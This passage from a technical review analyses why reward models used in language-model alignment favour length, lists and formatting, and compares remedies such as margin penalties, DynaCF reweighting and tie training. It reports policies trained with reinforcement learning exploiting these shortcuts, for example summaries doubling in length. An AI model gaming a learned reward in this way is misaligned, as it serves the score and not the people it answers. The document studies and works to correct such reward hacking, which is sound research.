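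The reward models agreed much less on newly generated text. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, so part of what a reward model learns depends on the representation it starts from. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that scores vary even when the representation is the same. Ten heads were trained on one frozen language model with the same data, and the variance of their scores for a given response averaged more than 4. That figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry loss.

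Despite these differences, the reward models shared their most conspicuous shortcut, a preference for longer summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train summarisers against five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and against the average of the five. Summaries became substantially longer with every reward model and doubled in length with the average, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In a third task, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter with every reward model, so the direction of the change in length again depended on the training data and not on the seed.

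All seeds share the preference for length, but this does not single out one of the four explanations, because each predicts it for a cue that is easy to extract and favoured by the labels. Lists are more useful for telling the explanations apart. On a dialogue task, about 8% of the preferred responses and 8% of the rejected ones contained lists, so lists had almost no average lead and early drift should not have produced a preference for them. After reinforcement learning, about half the answers contained lists for three of the five reward models. A likely reason is that some pretrained models represent lists much as they represent a property that annotators do reward, such as clear organisation, so training on that property also raises the score for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this, and reinforcement learning can turn a very small preference into a large change in the text.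 Padding the same answers and scoring them with all 25 reward models would directly measure the shared preference for length.

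## Do remedies aimed at one cause tell the causes apart?

Each of the four explanations suggests its own remedy. If gradient starvation makes reward models rely on length, a penalty on large margins should help. If the labels make length useful, developers have to change the training data. Seeing which remedy works would identify the cause if each remedy changed only the factor it targets, but most published remedies change several things at once.

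### A penalty on the margin

Spectral decoupling, the proposed remedy for gradient starvation, penalises a network's squared outputs. The natural version for a reward model adds $\tfrac{c}{2}m^2$ to the Bradley–Terry loss of each pair, where $m$ is the margin. No published experiment appears to have trained reward models with this penalty and measured their reliance on length. For a linear head, though, a short calculation shows how the penalty changes that reliance.

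While margins are small, the average gradient is $-\tfrac12\mu + \tfrac14\Sigma w$, and the penalty adds $c\,\Sigma w$. Let $w_c(t)$ be the weights after training time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) with a penalty of strength $c$. Starting from zero weights,

$$w_c(t) = \frac{1}{1+4c}\; w_0\bigl((1+4c)\,t\bigr).$$

The penalised run goes through the same sequence of rankings as the ordinary run, $1+4c$ times as fast. Its weights are all smaller by the same factor. With $c = 0.25$, 100 penalised steps give the same ranking as 200 ordinary steps.

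In the earlier example, length differed in every pair and a reliable quality cue appeared in 5% of them. After 100 ordinary steps the two weights were equal. With the penalty at $c = 0.25$, the quality cue would have about 1.8 times the weight of length at that point. The penalty does this by speeding up an unfinished run, not by curing gradient starvation, since the average residual weight in the example is close to one half with or without it.

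If training continues to convergence, the penalty worsens the model's relative reliance on length. The ordinary optimum gives the quality cue about 13 times the weight of length, and the penalised one only about 8 times, because the penalty discourages the large margins that a reliable cue warrants.

A fair test of starvation would therefore compare a penalised run with an ordinary run trained on $1+4c$ times as many fresh pairs. If the penalised model were clearly better on pairs of equal length, something other than speed would have to explain the improvement.

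Penalising the two scores instead of the margin $m$ would make the test harder to interpret. The sum of their squares is $\tfrac12 m^2 + \tfrac12(r^+ + r^-)^2$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so this also penalises the sum of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss ignores. Length varies a great deal between prompts (an essay compared with a date, say), and that alone would make the extra term push down the weight on length.

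### Down-weighting pairs that depend on surface cues

*DynaCF* describes a method that measures a reward model's dependence on surface cues during training and adjusts the weight of each pair accordingly. Before training, rule-based edits produce variants of each chosen response that keep its content but neutralise formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases. The current model then scores these variants against the unchanged rejected response. If $m$ is the original margin and $m_k$ the margin with variant $k$, the pair's weight in the loss is

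$$\max(0.1,\ 1 - s), \qquad s = \text{average of } |m - m_k| \;+\; \mu_{\text{flip}} \times \text{share of variants with } m_k < 0,$$

where $\mu_{\text{flip}}$ is a constant. If the chosen response leads by 1.2, and by 0.7 once its bullet points are gone, the pair gets a weight of 0.5.

As written, the formula applies the flip penalty to any pair whose edited margin is negative, even if the model already ranked the pair wrongly before the edit. In many of these misranked pairs, the preferred response will be plain and the rejected one elaborate, and these are the pairs that correct a shortcut.

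Weights of this kind also change the best fit to the data. If every WebGPT pair in which the longer response won gets a weight of 0.8, the weighted length agreement falls from 55.7% to 50.1%. This removes nearly all of the length cue, much as discarding pairs does. The average lead in length at the first step also disappears. DynaCF's weights, unlike NormBT's distance-based ones, depend on which response won, because the method edits only the chosen response. Success with such weights would fit the statistical account and early drift equally well.

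The experiments used reward models built on Qwen3 language models and trained on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. The main test was RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts and three versions of each response: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the same style as the incorrect response on Normal, and the plainer style on Hard. The gap between Easy and Hard scores measures reliance on style, and the Normal score measures how well the model judges quality when style gives no advantage to either response.

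With DynaCF, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on Hard and from 74.4% to 78.2% on Normal. The 8-billion-parameter model gained less, 4.6 points on Hard and 1.4 on Normal.

The timing of the measurements matters more for the question of cause. Computing the weights once, before training, gave an overall accuracy of 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%. Only computing them repeatedly improved on ordinary training, and more frequent updates gave higher accuracy, up to 73.1%. The paper's explanation is that an untrained model has not yet developed the dependence the method is supposed to detect.

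If early drift were the cause, a dependence on length would appear within the first steps, so the poor result after warm-up is weak evidence against early drift. It is weak because the comparison has no error bars, margins are still small at that stage, and the edits cover several cues besides length.

### Weights from susceptibilities

*Patterning in Practice* also gives each training pair its own weight, but calculates the weights from a finished reward model and keeps them fixed. The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference data. They then used noisy gradient descent to sample many parameter settings close to the trained one, and recorded each setting's loss on every training pair and every RM-Bench split.

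If the settings that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The susceptibility of split $i$ to pair $j$ expresses this as a covariance over the sampled settings,

$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\bigr],$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. The researchers chose a target: raise the Easy loss, and lower the Normal and Hard losses. They inverted the matrix $\chi$ to find the smallest set of weight changes that should produce this to first order, and trained a new model with those weights. About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs they swapped the labels.

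A second version set separate targets for each of five kinds of prompt, fifteen targets in all. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in percent, before and after each intervention.

| Method and language model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DynaCF*, Qwen3 4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 |
| *DynaCF*, Qwen3 8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| *Patterning in Practice*, 3 targets, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
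| *Patterning in Practice*, 15 targets, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 |

With three targets, the gain in accuracy on Hard almost exactly equals the drop on Easy, and accuracy on Normal fell slightly even though the target there was a lower loss. The new model relied much less on style but was no better at recognising quality. If style had been starving quality of training signal, accuracy on Normal should have improved. DynaCF's gains on Normal look more like what starvation predicts, but they would be more convincing if repeated over several seeds, as Patterning's results are averages over five.

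The same model's Easy accuracy on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Most of this drop was traced to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 recovered about two thirds of the loss and left the gain on Hard intact. In such pairs the longer response is better because it answers the question, so length carries real information about quality, which fits the statistical account. Weights based on word counts alone overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by far more.

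Reusing the weights on other language models gives the most useful result for telling the causes apart. Without any new susceptibilities, the three-target weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

Fixed weights reduce the average length advantage of preferred responses by the same amount whichever model trains on the data. If that advantage alone determined how much a reward model relies on length, Llama would have improved about as much as Gemma, but it did not. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference. It was five times higher for Llama than for the 9B Gemma model, but it was also four times higher for the 2B model, where the weights worked well. So part of the cause lies in the pretrained network. Simplicity bias could explain the result if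 different features are available in Llama. The statistical account could also explain it if Llama makes different errors in estimating quality.

The patterning figures are all less convincing because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result. On RewardBench 2, which they had consulted when choosing their settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 points with fifteen.

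### Ties and the gradient they produce

Moya and colleagues proposed tie training as a remedy for shortcuts that are part of the statistical optimum. The developer adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in shortcut features and labels one of each pair "chosen" at random. For length, a pair could be a correct answer and a padded version of it.

Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)]$. It is lowest when the margin is zero, that is, when the model scores both responses equally. Its derivative with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - \tfrac12$, which equals $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. For a linear head, the gradient is this number times the difference between the responses' features. In Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, the result appears as

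$$g_{\text{core}} = 0, \qquad g_{\text{shortcut}} = \tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d,$$

written here for a reward model, where $d$ is the difference in shortcut features. The core part is zero because the two responses have the same core features, so there is nothing for the gradient to multiply. Core weights can still change later, as the model refits them to the ordinary pairs once the shortcut weights have moved.

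Ties push harder against the shortcut the more the model currently relies on it. At a margin of 2, the factor is 0.38, while an ordinary pair that length ranks correctly by the same margin has a residual weight of 0.12. Ties therefore correct the model most strongly when such pairs have almost stopped contributing. When all weights are zero, every tie has a margin of zero and the average gradient from ties is zero, so ties don't change the direction of the first step. They affect training only after the model has begun to learn the shortcut.

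They also move the optimum. Suppose a shortcut is uncorrelated with the core features, ties make up a share $\tau$ of the training set, and squared differences in the shortcut average $\lambda_0$ in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in ties. For small margins, tie training multiplies the weight on the shortcut by

$$\frac{(1-\tau)\,\lambda_0}{(1-\tau)\,\lambda_0 + \tau\,\sigma^2}.$$

If ties differ in length about as much as ordinary pairs do, making ties 30% of the data reduces the length weight by 30%, from 0.23 to 0.16 on WebGPT. If the squared length differences are five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the weight falls by 68%.

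Moya and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chatbot rather than a reward model. The model had to recommend one of two invented hotels, whose quality depended on price, distance, star rating and other attributes. Seven irrelevant attributes, such as the age of the building and the number of employees, followed quality closely in training. At test time the researchers broke or reversed that link. Ties made up 30% of the training data in the runs that included them. In "strong" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best irrelevant attributes and the other had the worst. In "weak" ties, the irrelevant attributes still followed the small remaining difference in quality.

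| Training | Irrelevant attributes as in training | Link broken | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Weak ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Strong ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

(The 74.0% looks like an error, since the same source gives 74.5% and 77.8% for the two halves of that test set.) In a separate sweep, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the training set, and by about another 11 when they made up 50%. Ties also helped the small neural reward model from the earlier simulation. With the shortcuts reversed, it ranked about 25% of pairs correctly when trained without ties and about 70% when ties made up 25% of the training data.

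These effects are large, but they are weak evidence about why real reward models rely on length. The irrelevant hotel attributes followed quality almost exactly in the training data, so an ideal predictor would have used them too. The experiment was designed so that the reliance had a statistical cause, and ties fixed it. Ties would presumably also have reduced a reliance that came from simplicity bias or an unfinished training run, since the gradient from a tie depends on the margin the model gives it, not on how that margin arose.

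Unchanged accuracy on the ordinary test does not rule out that the model was using the irrelevant attributes to compensate for a poor estimate of quality, because removing them may lower accuracy only slightly. In the earlier example, the model's estimate of quality has noise variance 1 and length gets a weight of 0.29. Suppose we add 30% ties whose squared length differences are five times the usual size, and that padding does not affect the estimate of quality. In the linearised theory, the weight on length falls to 0.08, while the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly falls only from 77.3% to 76.1%. A change of that size would be barely detectable with a test set of 2,000 hotel pairs.

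### Choosing which ties to add

Some ties reduce reliance on the shortcut more than others, and a few increase it. In the selection experiments, Moya and colleagues calculated how adding one tie would change the shortcut's contribution to the margins. The effect depends on the tie's margin and on whether its push still opposes the current reliance after the model refits its core weights. If it doesn't, the tie increases the reliance. In simulations with linear models, the calculation correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties.

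This calculation requires the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of compute to estimate for a language model. A simpler rule is to keep the ties with the largest absolute margins. If the feature differences in the ties follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie with margin $m$ reduces reliance by an average amount proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so no other rule that uses only the margins does better on average.

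Choosing ties by margin worked about as well as the full calculation, and better on one task. The researchers again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a version of the hotel task and a second task in which the safe response to a prompt usually had more emojis during training and fewer at test time. With 500 ties chosen by margin, accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 92.1%, against 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage shrank as the selected set approached the whole pool, because the two methods were then choosing mostly the same ties.

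The selection rule is useful for studying cause because the margin a reward model gives a tied pair directly measures its reliance on the shortcut, without retraining or a benchmark. Researchers comparing explanations could track this margin for padded answers during training. DynaCF's edits produce a similar signal, but it also depends on the rejected response and combines several cues.

### Varying the data and the training separately

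Balancing, reweighting and ties all change the training data, which changes both the optimum and the path training takes towards it. If the reward model then relies less on length, either change could be the cause. To separate the two, an experiment has to vary the data and the training procedure independently.

The data factor could be whether training includes length ties. One set of reward models would train on ordinary preference pairs plus length ties, and the other on the same preference pairs plus an equal number of dummy pairs, each made of two identical responses. A dummy pair has zero margin and zero gradient, so it takes up training steps without adding any signal. Both sets would therefore train on the same preference pairs for the same number of steps.

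The training factor could have three levels: one pass with the usual optimiser, one pass with an added penalty on the squared margin, and a run on ten times as many fresh pairs from the same source. None of these changes the labels or the mix of pairs. For a clean comparison, the penalty should be small enough that it mostly affects the speed of learning.

Two measurements of each model would be enough. The first is the padding effect, which is the score gained by padding a correct answer divided by the score gained by correcting a wrong one. This ratio does not depend on the overall scale of the scores. The second is accuracy on pairs of answers of equal length.

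| Explanation | Ten times as many fresh pairs | Penalty on the margin, one pass | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Padding effect falls only as the network learns harder features | Little change | Padding effect falls, and reliance on another easy cue rises |
| Gradient starvation | Accuracy at equal length keeps rising | Helps more than a correspondingly longer run | Accuracy at equal length rises |
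| Statistics of the data | Padding effect stays the same | Little change | Padding effect falls, at a small cost in accuracy on the original pairs |
| Early drift | Padding effect falls | Helps as much as a correspondingly longer run | Large effect after one pass, smaller after the long run |

The predictions are clearest for a linear head on a frozen language model, where a researcher can also compute the optimum for each dataset and check how close each run came to it. Repeating the experiment with the whole network trainable would help isolate simplicity bias, which predicts clearly more reliance on the shortcut than at the optimum only when the lower layers can change.

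Real results would probably fall between the rows. If the long run removed half of the padding effect and ties removed most of the rest, unfinished training would account for roughly half of the reliance on length and the data for much of the remainder. The closest published experiment is the simulation with the small neural reward model. Moya and colleagues trained that model with and without ties on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs. Extra pairs improved its accuracy on reversed shortcuts only when the data contained ties, as the statistical account predicts, but they had built a statistical cause into the data. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for length in human preference data.
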